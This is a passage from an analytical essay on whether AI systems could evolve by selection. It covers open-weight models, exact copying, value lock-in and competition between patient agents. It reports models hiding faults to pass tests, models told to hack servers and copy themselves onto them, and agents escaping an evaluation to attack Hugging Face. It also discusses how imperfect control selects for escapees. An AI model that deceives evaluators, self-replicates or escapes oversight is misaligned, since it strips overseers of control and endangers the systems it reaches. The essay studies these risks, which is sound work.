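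Boudry mentions that newer models score better on alignment tests, which are meant to measure whether systems behave as people intend. These scores are evidence about $m$, but they are evidence about $y$ only if the tests are good. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that as systems become more complex, evaluators can judge only their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. A system that fails disastrously once in a million uses would pass 10,000 independent tests about 99% of the time. If people used it ten million times a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

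Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a dog with a rare flaw can bite only the people near it, while a flaw in a widely used model is present everywhere the model runs.

They also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that when a language model writes something deceptive, it is usually continuing the kind of story it has been given. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies. He thinks deception lowers a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that behave deceptively.

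This is a good reason not to treat every lie from a chatbot as an evolved strategy. But selection doesn't require the deceiver to want anything or to know that its future is at stake. If two candidate models share a fault, and one passes its tests because it hides the fault, the company is more likely to release that one. Retraining selects against the deception that testers notice, but it could leave the rest in place.

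### What is copied, and who chooses

Whether today's AI more than minimally meets the three conditions depends on which replicator we look at. There is plenty of variation, because companies release many models and users add their own instructions, tools and adapters. Models also differ a lot in how much they reproduce, because people run popular models on far more machines than unpopular ones.

All running copies of a model have the same weights, so they have no inherited differences for selection to act on unless somebody modifies some of them. A new model may have entirely new weights but inherit the methods, data and code that worked for earlier ones, so much of what evolves is the process for making models. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems that struggle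 to survive.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, resembles biological evolution more closely. According to a passage from the PNAS paper that Boudry quotes, it picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests the result. The new version may be better at writing code, including the code of later agents. The paper presents techniques like this as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that researchers chose the tests, that performance on them largely determines which agents reproduce, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. The process therefore still counts as breeding under the paper's own definitions.

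The case for calling today's AI systems an ecosystem is stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then copy and modify the model, so selection continues after it leaves the developer. The developer may select for docility, but platforms may select for engagement and attackers for the ability to do damage. The PNAS authors think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

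| Replicator | Source of new variants | What decides which ones spread |
|---|---|---|
| A company's private model | The company's training and redesign | The company's choices and its customers' |
| An open-weight model | Anyone who modifies it or merges it with another | The choices of many users, platforms and attackers |
| An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model that rewrites the agent | Tests that researchers chose |

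Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of people produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs without a central programme. He thinks many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. If some people breed AIs to be addictive or destructive, he argues, the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.

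That fairly answers who is responsible, but the outcome could still be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense. If every company picks the AI that takes the most customers from its rivals, the companies could end up with AIs that none of them wanted, even though each choice was deliberate. Dog breeders rarely faced that pressure, since owning a gentler dog didn't put anyone out of business.

### When an escape becomes a lineage

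In every case in the table, people still run the machinery that makes new copies. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay from 2022, argues that computers can't become our successors through evolution unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention and keep getting better at it. It adds that a system that only improves itself is not replicating.

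AI systems have quickly become better at the skills that replication requires. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that success on these skills in controlled settings rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025 (cited in Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

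Air and colleagues then tested the whole process at once. They instructed models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI model on it:

| Model | Release date | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Some open-weight models copied themselves. A small one, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of attempts. In a separate demonstration, it spread to three more machines, with each copy setting up the next. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

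The conditions were easy, however. The researchers told the models what to do and where to find each target. The targets lacked the defences of real systems and had the powerful processors needed to run a copy, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

A lineage sustains itself only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before it stops running. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, a copy that makes $n$ attempts produces $nq$ copies on average. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs more than three attempts. In another experiment with chains of copies, the success rate fell to 6% by the third step, so a copy would need about 17 attempts. Copies also refused the task in 327 of the 421 runs at that step, which would raise the number further. Refusals can't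 be relied on to stop a lineage, though, since none of the 114 runs at the previous step ended in one.

Even a chain of copies that grew without limit would not necessarily evolve. Each copy in the demonstration had the same weights as the last, and small differences in how it was installed gave it no lasting advantage to pass on. Müller and colleagues accept that self-replication by current systems is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it allows for a transition to an ecosystem.

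Whether AI systems act without permission is a separate question from whether they are evolving by natural selection. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. A commenter on Boudry's essay considers the incident a case of functional self-preservation and replication.

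The incident was a failure of control, and it counts against Boudry's description of AI systems as things that sit passively until somebody asks them a question. But the 1,200 agents that OpenAI launched for a test are not yet a lineage. To become one, they would have to leave copies that make more copies, without relying on OpenAI to launch them. An escaped agent that does damage and then stops has no descendants for selection to act on.

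Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would look for five properties:

1. The system can create new instances of itself.
2. Its instructions, memories, tools or other components persist from one instance to the next.
3. Something changes those components, such as retraining or self-modification.
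4. Some variants do better than others, for example by earning more or evading detection.
5. The system has access to the outside world, such as through a browser or cloud computing.

The agents in Air's tests could create new instances and had access to other machines, but their weights didn't change. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, change and selection, but its agents can't reproduce outside the experiment.

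A lineage with all five properties would still depend on people to make chips and generate electricity, as a parasite depends on its host. It couldn't permanently replace people unless it also took over those industries.

### How good does control have to be?

The PNAS paper compares attempts to control evolving AI with antibiotics. Imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it. Suppose a security program deletes 99% of the copies of one strain and 90% of another. Each time the program runs, the ratio of the second strain to the first rises tenfold. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers therefore want AI reproduction to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

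Imperfect control can work too, if it is good enough to make every strain shrink. Let $R$ be the average number of surviving copies that each copy leaves. If $R$ is below 1, a single escaped copy starts a lineage that dies out after an average total, including the original, of

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

copies. That is 2 copies if $R$ is 0.5, and 10 if it is 0.9. If one copy in a thousand happens to acquire a resistance that its descendants inherit, the chance that a given escape produces one is roughly 0.2% in the first case and 1% in the second. A thousand separate escapes at the higher rate would produce about ten. So control doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to act early, while the lineage is small, and escapes have to be rare. Open-weight models make the second requirement hard to meet, because anyone who has downloaded one can start another lineage.

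The PNAS paper also recommends that regulators treat adapters, modified versions and merged models as genetic material. Rana and Singh suggest that developers of high-impact agents keep records of these components so that inspectors can trace which ones each system inherited. They would also bar AI systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to be able to revoke each variant.

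Müller and colleagues justify strict rules by the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm from doing without a technology, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

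He thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release such agents anyway, by accident or on purpose, and that they would be very hard to eliminate. But he doesn't expect them to win. Hackers and defenders have spent decades in an arms race over computer viruses without a truly catastrophic result, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks only an AI that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond would threaten human existence.

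Parasites may be a good model for AIs that live on stolen computers, but not for AIs that could maintain their own machines. Those AIs would compete with us for land and energy, so they would gain from our absence. Boudry admits that our ancestors hunted several large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals were no match for an intelligent species with tools, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with tame AIs that are on our side. That defence depends on the tame AIs being as tame as their test results suggest.

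## Can copying be made so exact that selection has nothing to act on?

Boudry disagrees with Müller's team about whether people can control which AI systems spread. Engineers might also be able to build a safeguard into the replicators themselves by making them copy exactly. If every copy is identical to the original, no fitter variant can arise by accident, so nobody has to track one down afterwards.

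Cells can't copy their DNA exactly enough to leave selection nothing to act on. Bacteria make about one error per billion units of DNA they copy, according to the National Research Council's *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* (2005). *E. coli* has about 4.6 million units, so roughly one copy in 200 contains a new mutation. Cells also make copies from copies, so after a thousand generations only about 1% of lines of descent would still have the original sequence. DNA is a digital code, like software, but a cell has no master copy to check it against. Once a mutation gets past the repair machinery, later generations copy it along with the rest of the DNA. A computer can keep the original, compare each new copy with it and delete any that differ.

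### Catching the errors

Computers can also repair a damaged file without seeing the original, by using an error-correcting code. The simplest kind stores every bit three times and goes by the majority. If each stored bit has an independent chance $p$ of flipping between one check and the next, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2 .$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of a wrong majority is about three in a trillion.

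*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) relies on such codes in its argument about preserving values for millions of years. A reply in the paper's Forum discussion estimates how much storage this would take, assuming a typical error rate for computer memory and a daily check. If each bit is stored once, only 0.4% of bits last a billion years without flipping. With three copies of each bit, about a million errors remain in a petabyte of data. With five, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. Keeping all five copies at each of five sites, to protect against earthquakes and staff mistakes, brings the total to 25 petabytes. The system would also need electricity and replacement hardware for the whole billion years.

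A checksum detects errors but doesn't correct them. It is a short number calculated from a whole file, and if the file changes, the recalculated number almost certainly comes out different. A 256-bit checksum has $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, possible values. Suppose a lineage makes $10^{40}$ copies and random damage corrupts every one. The expected number of corrupted copies that pass the check is

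$$\frac{10^{40}}{2^{256}} \approx 10^{-37}.$$

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) suggest using a checksum as an activation key. A machine whose instructions fail the check would stop building or destroy itself.

The tiny number above covers only random damage and assumes that every copy is checked. If the checker failed for one copy in a billion billion, $10^{22}$ of those corrupted copies would get through unexamined. A person who wants to change the program can also calculate a new checksum for the new version. A secret key would make this harder for anyone who doesn't hold it. In practice, faulty checkers and people who deliberately change the program are much bigger risks than random damage that happens to pass the check.

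The Foresight Institute proposed going further and encrypting a replicator's instructions. A mutation in DNA often alters one protein slightly and leaves the rest of the organism working, which lets selection accumulate small improvements. Encryption would prevent such small changes because, as Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, changing a single bit would scramble all the instructions when the machine decrypts them, leaving it unable to build anything.

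Each machine would pass on the encrypted original, so a mistake in building one machine would normally end with that machine. However, Freitas and Merkle quote a warning that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, even though the blueprint never changes. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, but he doubts that they would help a machine reproduce much faster. In his example, a device copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a lucky fault cuts this to 999.99999 seconds. The faulty type would need about 100 million generations to double its numbers relative to the normal type. Growth would stop long before then, because fewer than 270 doublings would turn one device into $10^{80}$, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But he chose the size of the advantage himself, and a fault that saved a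 whole second would spread 100,000 times faster.

Drexler thought that self-replicating machines would not evolve unless someone deliberately made them able to. Freitas and Merkle contrast this with the self-replicating machine designed by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted his machines to become more complicated over time. Von Neumann preferred to store a list of building steps instead of a blueprint of the parts. Changing an early step can transform the finished machine, while changing a late one can fine-tune it, so selection has both large and small variations to act on. Freitas and Merkle want machines that can't evolve, so they recommend blueprints.

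### Too few errors and too many

Yudkowsky was replying to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger thought that limited resources and competitors who pass on their characteristics were enough to guarantee selection pressure. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure. He argued that evolution builds complex features only under much stricter conditions:

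- Replicators differ substantially, both in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce.
- The same characteristics go on helping reproduction.
- Inheritance stays accurate over many generations.
- New individuals frequently replace a significant fraction of the population.
- All this continues through many rounds.

Companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies, but a spin-off can't copy its parent's chief executive. If each spin-off keeps half of whatever made its parent distinctive, a great-great-grandchild keeps $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%, so anything selection achieved more than a few generations ago has mostly disappeared. By comparison, Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population. Bankruptcy weeds out incompetent companies, but people designed the complicated things that successful ones do.

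Godfrey-Smith, by contrast, requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble strangers. That is enough for one round of selection to change a population. Building something complex takes many rounds, each of which has to preserve the results of the last.

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how accurate the copying has to be. Suppose a replicator's advantage depends on $n$ units of information, and each unit has a chance $u$ of changing when the replicator is copied. A copy keeps the advantage with probability $(1-u)^n$, or about $e^{-un}$. If the best type makes $\sigma$ times as many copies as its competitors, it persists only if

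$$\sigma e^{-un} > 1, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad n < \frac{\ln \sigma}{u}.$$

This limit is called the error threshold. A type that reproduces twice as fast as its competitors but miscopies one unit in a hundred can maintain a sequence of at most 69 units. If it miscopies one in a billion, it can maintain nearly 700 million. Beyond the threshold, copying errors replace the best type with a mix of its mutants, even though selection still favours it.

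Evolution therefore needs some errors, but not too many. Error correction prevents accidental new variants, but it also keeps a lineage further from Eigen's limit, so selection can better preserve small advantages that depend on a lot of information. Suppose an upload's 1% advantage depends on a trillion bits, and flipping any one of them would ruin it. The lineage could keep that advantage only if fewer than about one bit in a hundred trillion flipped per copy. DNA copying isn't nearly that accurate, but copying with the codes described above could be.

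A replicator also doesn't have to evolve to take over. Yudkowsky's most frightening case is "grey goo", tiny machines that turn everything they reach into copies of themselves. They could consume the whole Earth without changing. Afterwards, there would be no spare material and hardly any deaths, so less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died. Exact copying would then guarantee that nothing more interesting ever evolved from the goo.

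### Preserving a set of values

If engineers can copy a program exactly for a million years, perhaps they can do the same for somebody's values. Lock-in means that a set of values or institutions is secure against change for a very long time. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, called lock-in one of the weakest points in his own case that this century could shape the very long run, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman tried to write one. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would make lock-in feasible for millions of years and plausibly trillions, but they don't argue that lock-in is likely.

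Written rules are a poor way to preserve values, because they don't cover situations their authors never imagined. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. But an institution could store a whole mind, either an upload or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant, and run it whenever a hard case came up. With error correction and backups in many places, this mind would be the same each time as the one the founders stored.

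The AI systems that do the institution's daily work are harder to keep constant, because they have to learn about a changing world. Error correction protects data against damage, but learning can change a system's goal even when the computer processes every bit correctly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting the systems to a tested state as often as possible and having copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For important decisions, they suggest starting many copies of the original mind, briefing each one differently, letting them argue and taking a majority vote.

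Voting works well on memory errors because most of them are independent. Suppose a judge reaches the wrong conclusion in 1% of cases. Five independent judges would produce a wrong majority in about one case in 100,000. Five identical copies of one judge, all briefed the same way, would make the same mistakes, so the error rate would still be 1%. Briefing the copies differently would help only if the mistakes depended on the briefing.

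A commenter in the Forum discussion gives the example of a civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce pleasure more efficiently, but the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that all the AIs share, and the design actually produces something else. A reply suggests giving most AIs narrow jobs and keeping them from doing anything that looks like philosophy, but adds that this seems like a bad idea. The restriction would prevent mistakes of this kind, but the civilisation would also be unable to discover mistakes its founders had already made.

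Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman identify other things that could prevent lock-in or end it:

- People might fail to make AI systems pursue the intended goals in the first place. The paper's three authors think misaligned AI would then probably rule the world.
- Rivals could overthrow an institution that lacked overwhelming economic and military power. Even with such power, the main uncertainty is whether hackers could cause worldwide damage.
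- An alien civilisation might turn out to be stronger.
- Usable energy will eventually run out, and some event might disrupt the whole universe before then.

They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by ceasing to change altogether. But they accept that one could reasonably argue that intelligent life will probably evolve towards maximal reproductive fitness.

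### Variation without copying errors

In Price's equation, exact copying sets the transmission term to zero but leaves the selection term unchanged. If a population contains several types, the fittest one gains share at least as reliably as it would with inexact copying, because its offspring are never a less fit type. Selection continues until only one type is left.

If a company scanned 1,000 people and copied all of them perfectly, competition could still fill the world with copies of one person. Choosing one candidate from 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, whereas Yudkowsky credits biological evolution with supplying thousands. Selection among fixed types therefore can't produce a new kind of mind, but it can determine which existing kind makes up nearly everybody.

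One reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out in a comment that a single step of selection can do great harm. Suppose small robots keep replicating until a separate circuit stops them. One robot whose offspring lack the circuit could start unlimited growth without evolving anything complicated. Encryption would protect against a mutation that removed the circuit, but not against a manufacturer who left it out.

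New types can also arise by recombination, even if every component stays exactly the same. If a mind has ten kinds of module and each comes in five versions, the modules can form $5^{10}$ combinations, or nearly ten million minds. Merkle warned in 1989 that sex, which recombines genes, is critical to evolution in nature, and suggested leaving it out of artificial replicators. Freitas and Merkle would also stop different kinds of replicator from exchanging instructions. Bostrom's market in mental modules would break both rules, as would the exchange of code and weights that Beren expects among AI systems.

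Learning adds variation after copying. Two perfect copies of an upload start to differ as soon as they have different experiences. If the more successful one becomes the template for the next batch, its descendants inherit what it learned, which happens only to a limited extent in biology. Some engineers would give up learning to prevent this. *To evolve or not to evolve*, on self-replicating machines that would use metals at the Moon's south pole, recommends error correction, fixed neural weights and no transmissions between machines. Those limits might suit a mining robot, but an upload working as a lawyer would have to learn about new statutes to stay employed.

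Finally, people and AI systems can change a design on purpose. Software companies already use checksums to make sure every customer gets the same program, and then release a new version a month later. Deliberate changes can be much larger than mutations, and exact copying preserves whichever ones succeed. Deliberate variants would stop appearing only if every owner refused to make them, including those who expect to profit.

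### Fixed goals and changing skills

A lineage might avoid the choice between stagnation and drift if it could hold its goals constant while it improved everything else. Whether it can depends on where a mind keeps its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an AI that keeps its goals in a separate file, so it could learn anything without changing them. The AI could protect that file by storing extra copies. If the file took up 1% of the AI's storage, keeping 25 copies in total would require only 24% more storage.

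Human goals, by contrast, appear to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which change as people learn. If AI systems or uploads are similar, protecting their goals means repeatedly testing or resetting whole minds. Shulman suggests examining copies of an upload with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. To stay stable, the lineage has to keep devoting resources to these tests and lose some of what its members have learned.

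Whether a lineage can afford to stay completely unchanged depends on how fast the world around it changes. Suppose an unchanging lineage and an adaptable one start with equal resources. The unchanging one initially grows faster by an amount $a$, because it spends nothing on learning or redesign, but its advantage falls by $b$ each year as its skills go out of date. After $t$ years, the ratio $R$ of its resources to its rival's is given by

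$$\ln R = at - \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2 .$$

If $a$ is one percentage point and $b$ is a tenth of a point, the unchanging lineage is ahead for 20 years, but after a century it has less than 2% of its rival's resources. If technology stops advancing, $b$ is zero and the unchanging lineage stays ahead permanently. Freezing a design would therefore be a bad strategy during rapid progress and possibly the best one afterwards.

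Random errors harm adaptable lineages too. One reply in the Forum discussion compares them to cancer, which rarely helps an organism. It suggests that errors might split a civilisation into squabbling factions that a unified enemy could easily defeat. If so, even an institution that didn't care about keeping its values would have a reason to prevent errors.

A lineage that lets its goals drift might grow faster than one that keeps testing them, but its founders have little reason to want that growth if their descendants end up pursuing different goals. A lineage that fixes only its goals can keep learning, so it need not fall behind in skill. It falls behind if protecting the goals takes too many resources, or if the goals themselves require resources that a rival would put into growth.

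## Must agents that value other things lose to those that value only growth?

Nearly every goal costs something. An agent that wants leisure, cathedrals or happy children has to spend resources on them, while one of Bostrom's fitness-maximizers would reinvest the same resources in its own growth. Suppose both earn a continuous return $r$ on what they own, and the first agent spends a fraction $c$ of its return on things it values for their own sake. After $t$ years, its holdings relative to its rival's are

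$$e^{-crt}.$$

At an annual return of 5%, an agent that spends 1% of its return each year will, after 1,000 years, hold 61% as much as a rival that started with the same amount and reinvested everything. After 10,000 years it will hold 0.7% as much. An agent that spends 10% of its return falls to 0.7% after only 1,000 years.

The figure for 10,000 years assumes impossible growth, since the rival's holdings would have to multiply by about $10^{217}$. If the rival's holdings grow by a factor of $G$, the spender ends up with $G^{-c}$ times as much as the rival, however long that takes. Even if the rival started with a single atom and ended with all $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, an agent that spent 1% of its return would still have 16% as much. But, as with the 5% and 6% types, the gap can widen without net growth. If both agents also lose 5% of their holdings each year to wear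 and tear, the gap widens just as fast.

How far an agent falls behind also depends on whether its spending on other things grows with it. Suppose an agent starts out using 10% of its return to keep eight billion people alive and comfortable, and the amount needed never rises. It soon has 90% as much as a rival that values only growth, and the ratio stays there, because the fixed amount becomes trivial as the agent grows. An agent can therefore look after the people who already exist and still keep pace in the long run. Turning a constant share of everything into happiness would leave it much further behind, unless it can postpone doing so.

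### Compete now, spend later

An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people can reinvest everything at first, just as its rival does, and create the people later. It gives up little by waiting. In the first example, everything the steady spender buys in 1,000 years is worth only about 1% of what it owns at the end, and it would own 65% more if it had waited.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2013 essay that evolution doesn't inherently favour self-interest. In his view, anyone who cares about the future, whatever their motive, has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend them. If you want to fill the universe with copies of yourself and I want to fill it with happy people, I won't spend all my resources on making people happy while you expand unopposed. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik 2013) quotes the essay at length, and Shulman makes a similar argument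 about settling space.

Christiano gives two reasons why the history of life looks so different. First, animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so they multiply only if their drives lead directly to reproduction. Second, parents can't reliably pass on their values, because children form their own views. Similarly, a foundation that wants to expand has to hire staff who have their own views. Neither limit would apply to agents that plan well and can choose their successors' values.

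Christiano expected selection among such agents to favour patience, because patient investors end up with most of the wealth and people who care about the next century put more effort into shaping it. Preferences about one's own near future would gradually lose influence. His median expectation was therefore that the future would be much more altruistic than the present. He also suspected that altruists would create most of the value, by his own standards, even if they controlled only 1% of resources.

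Christiano later called the underlying idea the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applied the idea to competition with AI. He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI does, so humans should expect to keep 99%. He credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

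If the assumption holds, competition between capable planners leaves their shares roughly where they started, whatever they value. But an agent can safely put off spending only under certain conditions:

- Its holdings are secure, so that nobody can seize what it has saved.
- Competition ends at some point. Otherwise spending always puts it at a disadvantage, and the right time never comes.
- It still has the same goals when the wait is over.
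- Its values don't require it to spend now, and don't forbid the methods that work best.

The first and third conditions are matters of degree. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance each year of losing either its savings or its original goals. It does better to wait another year as long as the return on its savings is higher than that chance. If returns fall over time, as they would for a civilisation expanding into space at a constant speed, the agent will eventually do better to spend. With a 1% yearly risk and a return of $3/t$ in year $t$, this happens after 300 years. Even a small risk matters over longer periods, since a 0.05% chance each year of losing its goals would reduce what the agent can expect to achieve just as fast as spending 1% of a 5% return.

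The fourth condition excludes many people's values. Someone who wants to relieve the suffering of people alive today can't accept happier people in a million years as a substitute, and someone who thinks lying is wrong can't copy a strategy that depends on lying.

Taylor's symmetry argument also requires a fixed total for the players to divide. A critic of the strategy-stealing assumption gives an example in which the total isn't fixed. Two players, A and B, compete, and at most one can win. Each values their own victory at 3 and shared ruin at 0. A is somewhat altruistic and values B's victory at 2, whereas B values A's victory at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both players. If A passes, B has the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

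If A passed, B would press the button, because $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ is better than the 1.5 B expects from passing. Passing is therefore worth only $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A has every option that B has and moves first, but loses because A would rather see B win than risk ruin. Two players with A's values would not have this problem, so the disadvantage depends on the opponent's values.

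### What survives in a market

Economists have studied a more precise version of the question, which is what kind of investor ends up owning everything. Lawrence Blume and David Easley helped to develop this theory of market selection. A simple model shows how it works. Each year, the economy either booms or slumps, and investors can bet on both. Investor $i$ saves a fraction $\beta_i$ of her wealth, spends the rest, and divides her savings between the two bets according to how likely she thinks each outcome is. If $p(s)$ is the true probability of outcome $s$ and $p_i(s)$ is the probability she assigns to it, the investor who comes to own almost everything is the one with the highest value of

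$$\ln \beta_i - \sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{p_i(s)} .$$

The first term is higher for people who save more. The second is a penalty for inaccurate beliefs, which is zero for someone whose probabilities are correct. Suppose booms occur in half of all years, but one investor thinks they occur in 60%. Her penalty is about 0.02, which slows her growth about as much as spending 2% of her wealth every year would. An investor with accurate beliefs could therefore give 2% of her wealth to orphanages every year and still keep up with a mistaken investor who gives nothing away.

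The formula includes how much investors spend but not what they spend it on. A patient altruist and a patient egoist with equally good forecasts do equally well, as Christiano's argument implies. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) similarly finds that if investors differ only in their forecasts of average growth, the one with the most accurate forecast will dominate. It concludes that the idea of market selection is valid in theory, at least in some modified form.

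These models assume that investors can't rob or deceive each other. The formula also assumes that they can bet on every outcome and all use the same betting rule. Real investors differ in how they treat risk, and *Despite Absolute Information Advantages, All Investors Incur Welfare Loss* (2024) lists this among the standard differences, along with patience and beliefs.

Some altruists could lose out because of their attitude to risk. Consider a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. An investor who stakes everything each time multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2 per round, but after 20 rounds the chance that she has anything left is about 0.004%. If she stakes a fifth of her wealth each time, it typically grows by about 2% a round. Someone who thinks, as Christiano does, that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good has a reason to stake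 everything each time, and would almost certainly end up with nothing. A large group of such altruists could avoid this by making independent bets and sharing the winnings. The group's wealth would then grow by nearly 20% a round, much faster than a cautious individual's.

### Patience and the wish for descendants

Hanson also expects selection for patience. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he argues that continued competition will eventually favour organisations and lineages that can plan for the distant future. Nations, firms and families don't need to coordinate for this to happen, because each gains by learning to plan further ahead. Hanson welcomes the change because he thinks our failure to take a long view is the world's biggest problem, but he has some concern that the new planners might have preferences that ordinary humans don't share.

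Billions of years of competition haven't yet produced many such planners. As Hanson points out in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, financial returns have long been well above growth rates, so a patient institution could buy influence over the future cheaply by saving. Few do. He considers three explanations:

- Genes still set our time preferences. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so parents value spending on the next generation about half as much as spending on themselves. Over a 25-year generation, this is a discount of about 2.8% a year.
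- Humans are so bad at long-term planning that institutions have learned not to trust their plans.
- Cultures haven't yet found good general methods of long-term planning. He leans towards this explanation.

A commenter prefers a simpler explanation, that people save little for their future selves because they will be old by then. An upload needn't age, and its copies start with all of its values, so neither ageing nor shared genes would give it a reason to discount the future.

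Selection can favor patience without favoring slow projects. A copy made early can make copies of its own, so in a growing population it is worth more than one made later. In an economy that doubled every five weeks, like the one Shulman considers, a project that took a year would have to return more than a thousandfold to beat immediate copying. The winning lineage might therefore turn down almost every year-long project, even if it cared about the next million years.

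Hanson also thinks a long horizon leaves less room for other values. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he observes that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and meals and make art all day, but someone who cares about the next decade needs a job. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but may not survive for decades. He complains that most people who claim to take a long view discuss what they want and assume that somebody will control the competition. One commenter defends them by arguing that if strong competition leads to the same result whatever we do, our choices matter mainly if competition is weak, so it makes sense to plan for that case.

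In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson makes a stronger prediction, which he calls one of the most disturbing he knows. With enough further evolution, he expects our descendants to know explicitly that what they want is more descendants. Humans have a jumble of desires that led to reproduction in the past, but a simple, abstract goal would help an agent work out what to do in varied and changing environments. He thinks this applies to artificial as well as biological descendants, and under any government that doesn't stop selection altogether. If a world government decided who could reproduce, for example, selection would favour whoever was best at gaining its approval. The only way he sees to avoid this is to stop evolution, or nearly stop it, which he thinks would risk a slow decline and isn't worth it.

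Christiano and Hanson agree about how the winners would behave for a long time, but not about why. An agent that expands so that it can later create happy people acts just like one that expands for the sake of expansion, until the first agent starts to spend. Selection can't favour one over the other before then unless the first agent's final goal slows its growth, perhaps because it spends too early or wastes effort working out how each decision serves that goal. A distraction that lowered its growth rate by 0.05 percentage points would have the same effect as spending 1% of a 5% return. Hanson's prediction therefore depends on final goals slowing growth, or on competition that never lets anyone stop expanding.

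Hanson later changed his mind somewhat. *More On Evolved Values* compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. People state their values partly to show which allies they support, and different alliances need different values to tell them apart. He therefore expects our descendants to profess values closer to ours than he had thought. That would matter little if they didn't act on those values, but Hanson adds that the more closely others can monitor an agent's decisions, the less its professed values can differ from its real ones without others accusing it of hypocrisy.

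### Would the patient agents be altruists?

Tomasik accepts that some altruists could remain competitive, but he expects them to be a minority. He thinks many of the feelings behind today's altruism are by-products of evolution and could disappear under stronger selection. Powerful agents would still cooperate, because they gain from returning favours. Compassion for beings that can offer nothing in return, such as animals, would be less likely to survive.

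He doubts that caring about the distant future gives altruists much advantage over strategic egoists. Corporations and rich people already strongly influence governments, and he doesn't see how focusing on the next million years would help anyone displace them. Altruists might gain influence by shaping advanced AI early, but rich egoists will invest in AI companies too. Egoists can also be patient, since someone who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care about the distant future.

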